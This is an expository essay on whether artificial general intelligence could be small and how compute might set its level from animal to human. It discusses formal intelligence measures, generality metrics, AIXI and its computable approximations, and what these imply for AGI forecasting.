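# Small general intelligence: whether it is possible, and how far compute sets its level between animal and human

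## What would a small general intelligence be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared it for. One view is that this generality depends on how a system works rather than on its size. A general system could then be small, and the computation available to it would determine whether it performed like a cat, a crow or a human. Discussions of AGI, by contrast, usually take human performance as the target and imagine a very large system.

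A 2021 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, illustrates the dispute. A user asked for imaginary histories, written as if from ten years later, of how AGI had come about. One contributor wrote a fictional retrospective dated July 2031, in which the narrator explains why so few people in 2021 saw what was coming. They thought AGI would take clever algorithms working at small scale. In the story, an invented DeepMind system called AlphaOmega rules this out in 2030 by proving that nothing much below the scale of a cat can be truly general, and that general intelligence is very difficult even below human scale.

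A reader objected to the part about human scale, arguing that if general intelligence barely fits into a human-sized brain, then evolution's blind search found close to the most efficient design possible, which would be surprising. The author replied that this was the reason for putting the limit at the cat.

The reply works only if cats are not general. In that case, the best possible design for a general mind would fit in a cat's skull, but evolution needed a human's, so evolution fell well short of optimal. If cats are already somewhat general, then evolution built a general mind at the smallest possible size, and the reader's objection applies to the cat. The author's partial answer was that size may matter far more than the algorithm once an algorithm is general enough. Evolution might then have come within a factor of ten of the best design without being improbably lucky.

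### Three claims in one

The exchange runs together three claims that need separate arguments:

- Generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks a system can handle or learn, does not depend on the system's size.
- There is (or is not) a minimum size, a least amount of computation or memory with which general intelligence is possible.
- Above any such minimum, computation sets the level, meaning how difficult the tasks are that the system can handle, whatever their range.

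The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how hard those tasks are. A chess program beats nearly every human but can do nothing else, while a cat can find food, avoid dogs and learn which door is likely to open, none of which is hard by human standards. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the difficulty of making AI safe, goes further and argues that general intelligence is all or nothing. It is rather like the property that lets one ordinary computer run any program that another can run, which a machine either has or lacks, and which does not take much to have. On this view, all general minds are equally general but differ in other ways, such as how much compute the general part of the mind gets. The essay presents this as a departure from what most AI researchers think. *AGI in sight* offers less theory but also separates generality from level, claiming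 that general AIs already exist but are not powerful enough to count as AGI proper.

All this is compatible with a minimum size for general intelligence. A general reasoner may be useless without a rich model of the world, and that model takes up room. Turing (1950) suggested another kind of threshold, using the analogy of an atomic pile. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if the pile is larger. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical, and animal minds are "very definitely subcritical". He did not offer this as a convincing argument, and it concerns how readily a mind produces ideas more than how general it is. But it shows how a smooth increase in size could produce an abrupt change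 in what a system does.

Size may be the wrong thing to look at when judging whether a system is generally intelligent. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that language models improve predictably as they grow, but argues that higher test scores are not evidence of general intelligence, because the tests do not cover all of its structural requirements. If that is right, a system could reach a much higher level while its generality remained in doubt.

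The claim that compute sets the level of intelligence resembles a hypothesis by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, which McCarthy (2007) repeats in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*. Jensen hypothesized that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only quantitatively. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took the differences to be in speed, short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories that can be retrieved. Extending the hypothesis from humans to cats and crows gives very nearly the small-AGI view. McCarthy thought AI was in the reverse position, with plenty of speed and memory but too few of the mechanisms.

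The claim's supporters also tend to leave out that compute can set the level only for a given method. Better methods reach the same performance with less compute (usually called algorithmic progress), so two general systems on identical hardware could differ a great deal. Even the *Least Forgiving* essay lists several other things that vary between general minds: how often they use the general part, how easily instinct overrides it, and how skilled they are at directing it.

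### Neurons, parameters and operations

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that signal to one another across connections called synapses. A human brain has roughly 80 to 100 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, a commonly used round figure. An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. People who compare networks with brains often treat one parameter as equivalent to one synapse, but this is a convention, and nobody has measured how many parameters match a synapse.

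The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that "compute" can refer to chips or to the number of calculations they can perform, and that AI systems need it both when developers build them and when people use them. Here it means an amount of calculation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total calculation used to make a system learn, measured in FLOP. Running compute is the calculation per second that the trained system needs in use, measured in FLOP/s. These quantities are enormous, so people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

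A language model with one billion (10^9) parameters takes up two gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. To produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2 × 10^9 FLOP. At ten tokens a second, it therefore needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Training takes far more computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of this size trained on a large dataset. The model would have to generate ten tokens a second for about 160,000 years to use that much. The human brain has about 100,000 times as many synapses as this model has parameters.

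The Commission's figure comes from a rule that ties generality to scale. If a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, the Commission takes this as a sign that the model is general-purpose. Recital 98 of the Act, which the Commission quotes in its guidance, likewise treats having at least a billion parameters and being trained on a large amount of data as a mark of significant generality. Above a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The lower threshold thus uses compute as a proxy for generality, and the higher one uses it as a proxy for level. Both are practical measures that officials can check in advance, rather than a theory of generality. The Commission allows that a model above the lower threshold may lack generality and that a model below it may have plenty.

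### Four senses of "small"

A system can be small because its program is short, it needs little memory, it takes little compute to run, or it took little compute to train. People arguing about small AGI often switch from one of these meanings to another.

Turing treated most of them separately when he asked what a machine would need to play the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. On memory, he noted that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9. (The billion-parameter model above takes up sixteen times that.) He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The difficulty was writing the program. At his own rate of a thousand digits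 a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, which comes to about 10^9 digits, as much as he had allowed for memory.

Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Such a machine has a short program but needs a large memory and a long education, because its content comes from training instead of the program. AGI could therefore take surprisingly few lines of code and still need a building full of chips.

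McCarthy describes a mathematical measure of shortness, in which the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that generates it. In general, nobody can prove that a given program is the shortest. The measure also ignores how long the program takes to run, so an object with low complexity may still take a lot of compute to generate.

Blockhead is the standard example of a system with a vast memory that does almost no calculation. It is an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every possible exchange. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the table's size at about 10^400 bits, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Real mixture-of-experts models also use more memory to do less calculation, though to a lesser degree, because only a small part of the network works on any one token. *Estimating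 the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that such a model can have a very large number of parameters and still do quite a lot with relatively few FLOP.

A computer with enough memory but a thousandth of the speed can run the same program and reach the same answers, but it will take a thousand times as long. Its level is unchanged unless there is a deadline, so a cat-sized amount of running compute might support a very slow human-level intelligence rather than a cat-level one. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, makes the related point that extra hardware could go into speed, greater intellectual power or more copies of the same AI. The small-AGI view uses "level" to mean only intellectual power.

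A system can need little compute to train but a lot to run. The old brute-force chess programs needed no training, because people wrote their rules by hand, but according to McCarthy, one had to examine 200 million positions per second to beat a world champion. He thought that when a computer needs so much calculation to match a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. If he was right, the compute an existing system uses is an upper bound on what its task requires, and the true requirement may be far lower.

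Another usage sets no fixed size. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) calls a model small if present-day technology can deploy it widely and it responds fast enough to be useful to a person. That is sensible for engineers, but the size that counts as small then grows with every generation of hardware. This definition therefore can't supply a minimum size in the sense of the 2021 exchange, which would have to be fixed.

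### What the answers would do to a forecast

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument that several AI researchers have made in some form. The argument is that processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within several decades, and that somebody will probably develop human-level software within two decades after that. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. This conclusion depends mainly on the second step, which assumes that hardware is the main constraint.

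If compute sets the level of a general intelligence and the minimum size for one is low, forecasting is mostly a matter of plotting compute against time and marking where the crow, the cat and the human fall. General systems would appear at animal level first, and people would have some years to watch them improve. If the minimum size were near the human end, people would not have those years. No general system could exist below that size, so forecasters could not use the absence of a cat-level AGI to judge how close a human-level one was.

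If general intelligence needs little compute and hardware passed the minimum long ago, what is missing is the knowledge of how to build it. McCarthy held this view, writing in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In that case, hardware trends can't predict when AGI will arrive, and it could be next year or in fifty years. Whenever it arrives, there will already be a stock of computing hardware that, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes, its owners can turn over to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. The first general system need not pass through the level of a cat, because nobody would have a reason to limit it to a cat's compute.

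Sandberg argued that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need the largest machine its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, the AI will arrive late, when there is already enough hardware to immediately run many copies, or faster and bigger versions. He found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth. His evidence that software was the bottleneck is now dated. He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. That was before large language models, whose performance follows scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate it to model size, data and compute.

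A low minimum also leaves more room for AI to improve without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems that do AI research find better architectures and training methods, and so become far more capable on existing hardware. How far the loop could run depends on how inefficient present systems are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* suggests that they are very inefficient, describing today's very small models as "quite far from being optimally designed and trained".

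The *Least Forgiving* essay argues that a small AGI would be hard to recognise. Specialised routines would still produce nearly all of its behaviour, so from outside it would look like a capable system that was not general. Developers might pass cat-level general intelligence without noticing and keep adding compute.

All of these forecasts assume that there is one general ability for compute to raise. McCarthy doubted that intelligence is a single thing. He said it involves many mechanisms, and that computers could carry out only some of them. A forecaster who agrees with him can't extrapolate a single trend, and has to estimate when someone will work out each missing mechanism.

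## Can generality be separated from level?

A cat-level AGI would need both a wide range and a low level. The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence can't describe that combination because it adds range and level together. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins with an informal version, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment it acts on, such as a game or a maze, sends back observations and a reward. Legg and Hutter use reward to convey the goal because explaining a goal in words doesn't work well even with a dog or a cat.

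Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, by the shortest-program measure that McCarthy described. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

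Suppose one agent collects half the available reward in every environment, while another collects all of it in environments that make up half the total weight and none in the rest. Both get the same score, so the score doesn't show how evenly an agent performs across environments. The weights don't fix this, because they depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter point out that an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

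Under the formula, a small system could be more general than a big one. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learner whose program would fit on a page. The learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It learns simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue earns reward only in chess, a single environment with a small weight, so the learner gets the higher score.

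The same learner also shows a problem for the claim that generality doesn't depend on size. It fails at a game that rewards it for alternating between "up" and "down", because its table has no column for its own previous action. If the table covers the last two steps, it succeeds. The method is the same and does better with more memory, as the small-AGI view suggests, but the extra memory also widened the range of games the learner could play, and this game is a very easy one. The table grows steeply with the number of steps it covers. With ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward per step, a table covering six steps may need a million rows.

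Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside the agent, so their score doesn't account for how much compute the agent uses. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is not computable. Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a given scope of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from what that experience prepared it for. He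 designed the ARC puzzles to test this. To illustrate differences in learning efficiency, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions of hours and are still working up to motorways and snow.

Chollet's definition keeps range separate from level, since anyone who uses it has to say which tasks are in scope. But it also includes how much experience a system needs, which the small-AGI view tends to leave out. A small system could have a wide range and still learn very slowly, or it could learn quickly but stop improving at a low level.

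### Two numbers instead of one

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure generality and level separately. They order tasks by difficulty and plot the share that an agent solves at each difficulty. Capability, their term for level, is the area under the curve. Generality depends on the curve's shape. A fully general agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so its curve drops straight down at that point. If an agent fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones, its curve falls more gradually.

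If ψ(h) is the share solved at difficulty h, the definitions are:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh
- Generality: Γ = 1/S

Take three invented agents and 100 tasks, spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | What it solves | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 4, half from 4 to 6 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
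| B | Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | Everything up to difficulty 1, half from 1 to 3 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For A, M is 13, so its spread is √(26 − 25) = 1. For B, M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. A and B have the same total score, but A is five times as general. B could be a specialist that has mastered half the subjects on the test and knows nothing about the others. C solves far fewer tasks than either but is exactly as general as A, because its curve is A's curve moved three units towards the easy end. A small AGI would look like C. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves ask whether there could be a general assistant that does only a wide range of simple things.

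So the idea of a small AGI is at least coherent. But an agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero, which makes it perfectly general by the formula. Generality is interesting only in a system that already has some capability, and the formula has no threshold for that.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found that capability and generality do not always rise together in practice. They asked 48 people and 12 computer programs to continue series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed a different pattern. Across 13 comparisons involving people, other animals and machines, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.32 and 0.32 in all but one. The exception was object recognition, at 0.92, which the researchers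 suspected was a product of their experimental set-up.

Most of these tests, however, cover only one kind of task, such as mazes or letter series, so they measure how evenly an agent performs within that kind and reveal little about its range across kinds. On a version of the measure where 1 means perfectly general and 0 means that success is unrelated to difficulty, the programs in two computer chess championships averaged 0.73 and 0.41, while people solving mazes averaged 0.31. The chess programs scored well because they tended to beat weak opponents and lose to strong ones. Chess programs are not more general than people, so the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the formula.

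Two other schemes start from a list of human abilities. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats performance and generality as separate axes. A system can be narrow or general, and its performance runs from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, up to "superhuman". The paper classifies ChatGPT as emerging and general, and Deep Blue as narrow but high-performing. These axes are the right ones for the small-AGI question, but the performance scale has no level for a general system well below an unskilled human, such as a crow-level AGI.

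*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, replaces the two axes with a profile of ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, measured against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored a little under 60% but got zero for long-term memory storage. The profile shows where a system is weak, but the total has the same fault as Legg and Hutter's number. A system with half marks on all ten abilities gets the same 50% as one with full marks on five and zero on the rest.

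### One method or many

These measures describe what a system does. Whether a general system could be small also depends on what enables it to do many kinds of tasks, and people disagree about what that is.

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that a single method produces generality. He starts from Turing-completeness, the all-or-nothing property that lets one computer run any program that another can run. He thinks human thought is similarly universal, because people can form a concept of any mathematical object and then treat a mass of detail as one new thing, as when they think of a crowd of traders as a market. He adds that any capable agent needs this universality, because the world is too large to fit in a mind. An agent has to summarise the world, and each level of summary follows its own rules, so the rules of chemistry differ from those of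 geopolitics. An agent that can't model arbitrary new rules will get stuck, so he concludes that every general mind must be general in the way that humans are.

In a discussion below the essay, Ruthenis says that a general mind needs more than Turing-completeness. It also needs a planning method that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. His example is a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, is told the rules, and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. That person would probably win easily, and would have worked out that the centre square is valuable without playing a single game. Ruthenis thinks this planning method distinguishes general minds from others.

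A commenter accepts the essay's comparison with Turing-completeness but draws the opposite lesson. Computers passed that low threshold decades ago, and programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without a great jump in ability. The commenter thinks progress comes from accumulating useful content, such as concepts and rules of thumb, and that humans outdid other animals because language let them accumulate it across generations.

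Another problem with the comparison is that Turing-completeness requires unlimited memory, which no real machine or brain has. What a real machine can compute depends on how much memory it has, and two machines with the same universal design can differ enormously in the problems they can solve within the lifetime of the universe. Ruthenis treats this limit as merely quantitative, and for his purposes it may be, but it is the main question for a small AGI.

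Others think that range comes from many methods. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses. On the compact hypothesis, some single procedure is efficient across all the kinds of problem that the real world contains. On the ensemble hypothesis, no such procedure exists, and general intelligence consists of many narrow problem-solvers together with some way of choosing, making and coordinating them. The essay's author tentatively favours the ensemble, and offers three main reasons:

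- The brain has specialised parts. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and very rarely the reverse happens. Specialisation also increases with experience: babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones at six months, but by nine months they are better with human faces.
- People seem to get good at chess or the piano by developing circuits for chess or the piano, which help little with anything else.
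- According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. One method can beat another only where the problems have some structure that it can exploit.

The third reason proves little on its own, since real problems do have structure. The author agrees, and relies on the brain to show that there isn't enough structure for one method to exploit everywhere. But the brain also provides evidence for the opposite view. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, as one would expect if the tissue could learn many things and specialised only in whatever input it received.

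The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar view from outside neuroscience. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he argues that most of the value of tools in industry, education and business comes from a great many specific ones, and little from the most general, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different. He suspects that people expect intelligence to have a simple essence because they associate it with brilliant academics, and academics like simple essences. He says he would change his mind if someone showed him single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

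If the ensemble hypothesis is right, generality depends on size. Each kind of problem would need its own solver, and each solver would need memory, so a system with a thousandth of the memory would have to leave some solvers out.

A commenter on the *Compact* essay pointed out that this reasoning leaves out a possibility between the single method and the fixed set of tools, a mind that uses special-purpose processes but can make new ones when it needs them. The author replied that this was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis had meant. This concedes a lot, because the machinery that makes the tools could be small even if the finished tools take up a lot of space. A small system might be able to learn chess, navigation or cooking, but have room for only one at a time.

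"Range" can therefore mean the tasks a system can handle now or the tasks it could learn, and these probably require different amounts of storage. The tasks it can handle now depend on how much it has stored, whereas the tasks it could learn depend on its learning method, which might need much less storage. Most claims that generality is independent of size are plausible only for the range a system could learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also distinguish actual from potential generality, and they measure actual generality in all of their experiments.

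They themselves think generality comes by degrees, with no point at which an agent becomes simply general. They support this with an argument from limited resources. Suppose an animal faces two easy situations and one hard one, all equally common and equally rewarding. If its brain can handle either the two easy ones or the hard one, it does better to handle the two easy ones. Limited resources would then favour range over level, and a small brain would have more reason to be general than Hanson's argument suggests. This argument depends on the situations being equally common, since an animal that spends its life on one hard task should specialise in it.

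### A chess engine, a language model and a crow

The chess engine is the easy case because all three views count it as narrow. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Ruthenis would say that the engine lacks the general method, and for Hanson it is one of the thousands of tools that a mind needs. On the view that generality comes by degrees, the engine is very capable at a small fraction of tasks, and its generality over a broad set of tasks would be close to the minimum.

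Writers disagree about whether language models are general. In 2023, Ruthenis argued that the models of the time were not general at all. If a prompt says that a made-up word such as "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, the model answers 2. He took this to mean that the model puts the word into a ready-made routine with a blank for variable names, and he thought that everything else it did worked the same way, through a vast tree of such routines. In his view, training builds the routines, and the finished model can't add new ones. He admitted that this is hard to test, since a model with enough routines will manage most new tasks by combining old ones. A critic replied that people once thought mathematics, strategy games and language all needed a core of generality, and that each turned out not to.

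If Ruthenis was right about how language models work, they are close to what the ensemble hypothesis predicts, which is a very wide range that takes a very large system to hold. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that it makes little economic sense to train many specialised AIs when one large model can absorb all their skills. That counts against Hanson's picture of separate tools from separate inventors. It is weaker evidence against the ensemble hypothesis, because a single network trained by a single method can still contain thousands of narrow circuits, and the hypothesis would lead one to expect that the model has to be so large. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described the language models of 2021 as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. That nearly describes agent C, except that those models were among the largest programs in existence.

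The crow matters most to the small-AGI view because its brain is small. Ruthenis doubts that animals have the general method. He says an animal that tastes a new fruit learns at the same moment what the fruit is and whether to eat it, but it can't learn the rules of a game from a description and work out a strategy in advance. His critic thinks this test is unfair, because an animal without language can't understand the description, whatever planning method it has, so its failure shows only that it has no language. The critic seems right, which leaves open whether crows have the general method. Ruthenis also argues that if there were no general method, some animals would do things that humans could never make sense of, and we don't see this. But we couldn't distinguish such behaviour from behaviour that nobody has understood yet.

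Hanson would expect a crow to have a set of tools fitted to a crow's life, and he doesn't think simple animals are easy to copy. In 2019 he said that even with as much hardware as an insect has, people could not yet solve all the messy problems that insects solve. On the view that generality comes by degrees, a crow's generality can be plotted as a curve, like anything else's, but only after someone tests the crow on enough kinds of task.

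Ruthenis doesn't think an AGI could be very small, even though his view seems at first to suit a small AGI best, since a small mind could have the whole general method and lack only the compute to take it far. His critic asked whether the simple neural networks of 1995 might already have been past the threshold. Ruthenis answered that the general method is useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb, and that those networks were far too small to hold them. If a method that simple had been useful at that size, he said, programmers would have found it by hand last century and would be using it everywhere. The critic replied that a method can be simple and general without being efficient, so programmers may have had it for decades and found little use for it.

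The ensemble hypothesis allows a more limited kind of small AGI. With little compute, a system could cover many kinds of problem shallowly or a few of them well. It could cover as many kinds as a human, at a lower level, only if the tools for easy versions of a problem are much smaller than the tools for hard ones, which may well be true. A tool for adding two-digit numbers is smaller than a tool for algebra, and the hypothesis's supporters have not shown that shallow coverage of everything takes a lot of compute. Their best reply is Hanson's point about insects, that a task that looks shallow often needs a lot of specific machinery.

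If generality comes by degrees, a small AGI is an agent with a steep curve near the easy end, and more compute should push the curve to the right. Even if these curves are accurate, Ruthenis could object that they measure skills a system already has, when the question is whether it can acquire new ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest adding learning tasks to the difficulty scale, graded by how much help and exploration they need, but they describe this as a research programme for years to come. Their results so far suggest that more capable agents are usually about as general as less capable ones. But they sorted their agents by capability, not size, so these results don't show whether giving one system more compute would move its curve without changing the shape.

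## Does theory set a minimum size?

Mathematical work on general agents began with an ideal agent that has no size limit. Marcus Hutter, who later devised the universal intelligence measure with Shane Legg, defined an agent called AIXI that gets the highest possible score on that measure. AIXI can be defined in one line, but no computer can run it. Other researchers have since made simplified versions that can run, and Legg has proved a limit on how simple a powerful learner can be.

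### AIXI

AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates the observations and rewards it receives. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action at time t as:

a(t) = argmax Σ … max Σ [r(t) + … + r(t+m)] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI learns through the last sum, which covers every program q that reproduces everything AIXI has observed so far and then produces the future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and shorter programs get more weight, as simpler environments do in the universal intelligence measure. Suppose pressing a button has produced a coin three times. A 10-bit program in which the button always produces a coin fits the evidence, and so does a 15-bit program in which the coins stop after three presses. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight, so AIXI predicts another coin. If no coin comes, the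 shorter program no longer fits the evidence and drops out of the sum.

The rest of the formula does the planning. AIXI goes through every possible sequence of actions and observations up to m steps ahead and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later. With four actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward, looking ten steps ahead means considering 40^10, or about 10^16, futures. A computer could do this slowly, but it could not do the learning, because there are infinitely many programs and no procedure can determine in general which of them will ever produce their next output. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that an agent built to this design would compute forever and never act.

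AIXI needs very little experience, though. If the shortest description of its environment is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors in its predictions add up to no more than about 693, however long it runs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers this separation of learning speed from computing time one of the theory's key insights. In his example, anyone who knows the two prime factors of a large public number can decode certain messages. AIXI would learn to decode them after very few attempts because "find the factors and use them" is a short program, although running it would take an extremely long time.

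### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each of them t steps of calculation per action. It works like this:

1. Before it starts, it writes out every string of a certain length and keeps the ones that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
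3. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, observes what happens and goes back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a bad program could win every time by promising an enormous reward.

Each action takes about t × 2^l steps, because there are about 2^l programs to run. The figures in the table are for t = 1,000 and a hypothetical machine that performs 10^15 steps per second.

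| Program length l | Programs to run | Steps per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 10^6 | a billionth of a second |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 10^9 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 bits | 10^15 | 10^18 | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 10^33 | 40 billion years |

Fifty bits is about six characters of text, so even the third row allows only trivial programs. The table also leaves out the search for proofs, which takes about p² × 2^p steps for proofs of p bits. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. If a 50-bit program needed a 100-bit proof, the same machine would spend about 400 billion years on this search before it could start.

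AIXItl is a tiny program. Its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits, so doubling the time limit t makes it longer by about a bit. Yet Hutter proves that, judged by provable estimates of reward, it does at least as well as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. He infers that if some program can outperform humans, AIXItl can too, given high enough limits and an enormous amount of extra time. He concedes that some programs might act well but be unable to justify their actions with a proof, and AIXItl would never use them. With that reservation, theory sets almost no minimum on the length of a human-level program, though a program this short has to search for everything it doesn't contain.

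### A version that runs on a workstation

Veness and colleagues made AIXI practical by replacing both halves of the formula. To learn, their agent considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and it still gives simpler models more weight. To plan, it simulates a sample of possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. They tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules beforehand.

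On eight of the tasks it came close to the best possible play, using the following resources on a workstation with eight processor cores:

| Task | Moves of experience | Simulated futures per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
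| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In Tiger, the agent has to decide whether to give up some reward for unreliable information about which of two doors hides a tiger. In the extended version, it also has to stand up before it opens a door, but can listen only while sitting down. Both versions took a hundred times as many simulations per move as the four-cell maze. The poker game took no more simulations per move than the maze, but a thousand times as much experience. "Compute" here therefore includes both the calculation before each move and the calculation spent on learning, and the tasks differ in which they need more of.

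The ninth task was a version of Pacman in which the agent had only short-range information about walls, food and ghosts. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the best way to play it. The agent's score rose with both experience and the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

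This result clearly supports the small-AGI view, because the same method plays both poker and Pacman, and plays better with more compute. But method still mattered at a fixed budget. When the researchers swapped in a cruder planner and kept the experience and number of simulations the same, the average reward per move in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97, though it hardly changed on most of the other tasks.

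The agent also lost much of AIXI's range when it became small enough to run. In Pacman, it based its predictions on the last 96 bits of its history, which covers fewer than four moves at 26 bits each. Veness and colleagues adjusted this memory and the planning distance for each task, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. More compute would allow a longer memory, but they warn that tasks requiring a large model of this kind would take a prohibitive amount of experience to learn. The agent is general over a class of simple worlds, and compute raises its level within that class.

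### Legg's theorem

AIXItl is a short program, but it is far too slow to be practical. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable prediction method can be both simple and extremely powerful, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

He considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point. Complexity, K, is again the length of the shortest program, whether for a sequence or for a predictor. The theorem is:

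If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

For any given predictor, the proof builds an infinite sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the digits before it. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so p's own complexity must be at least about n.

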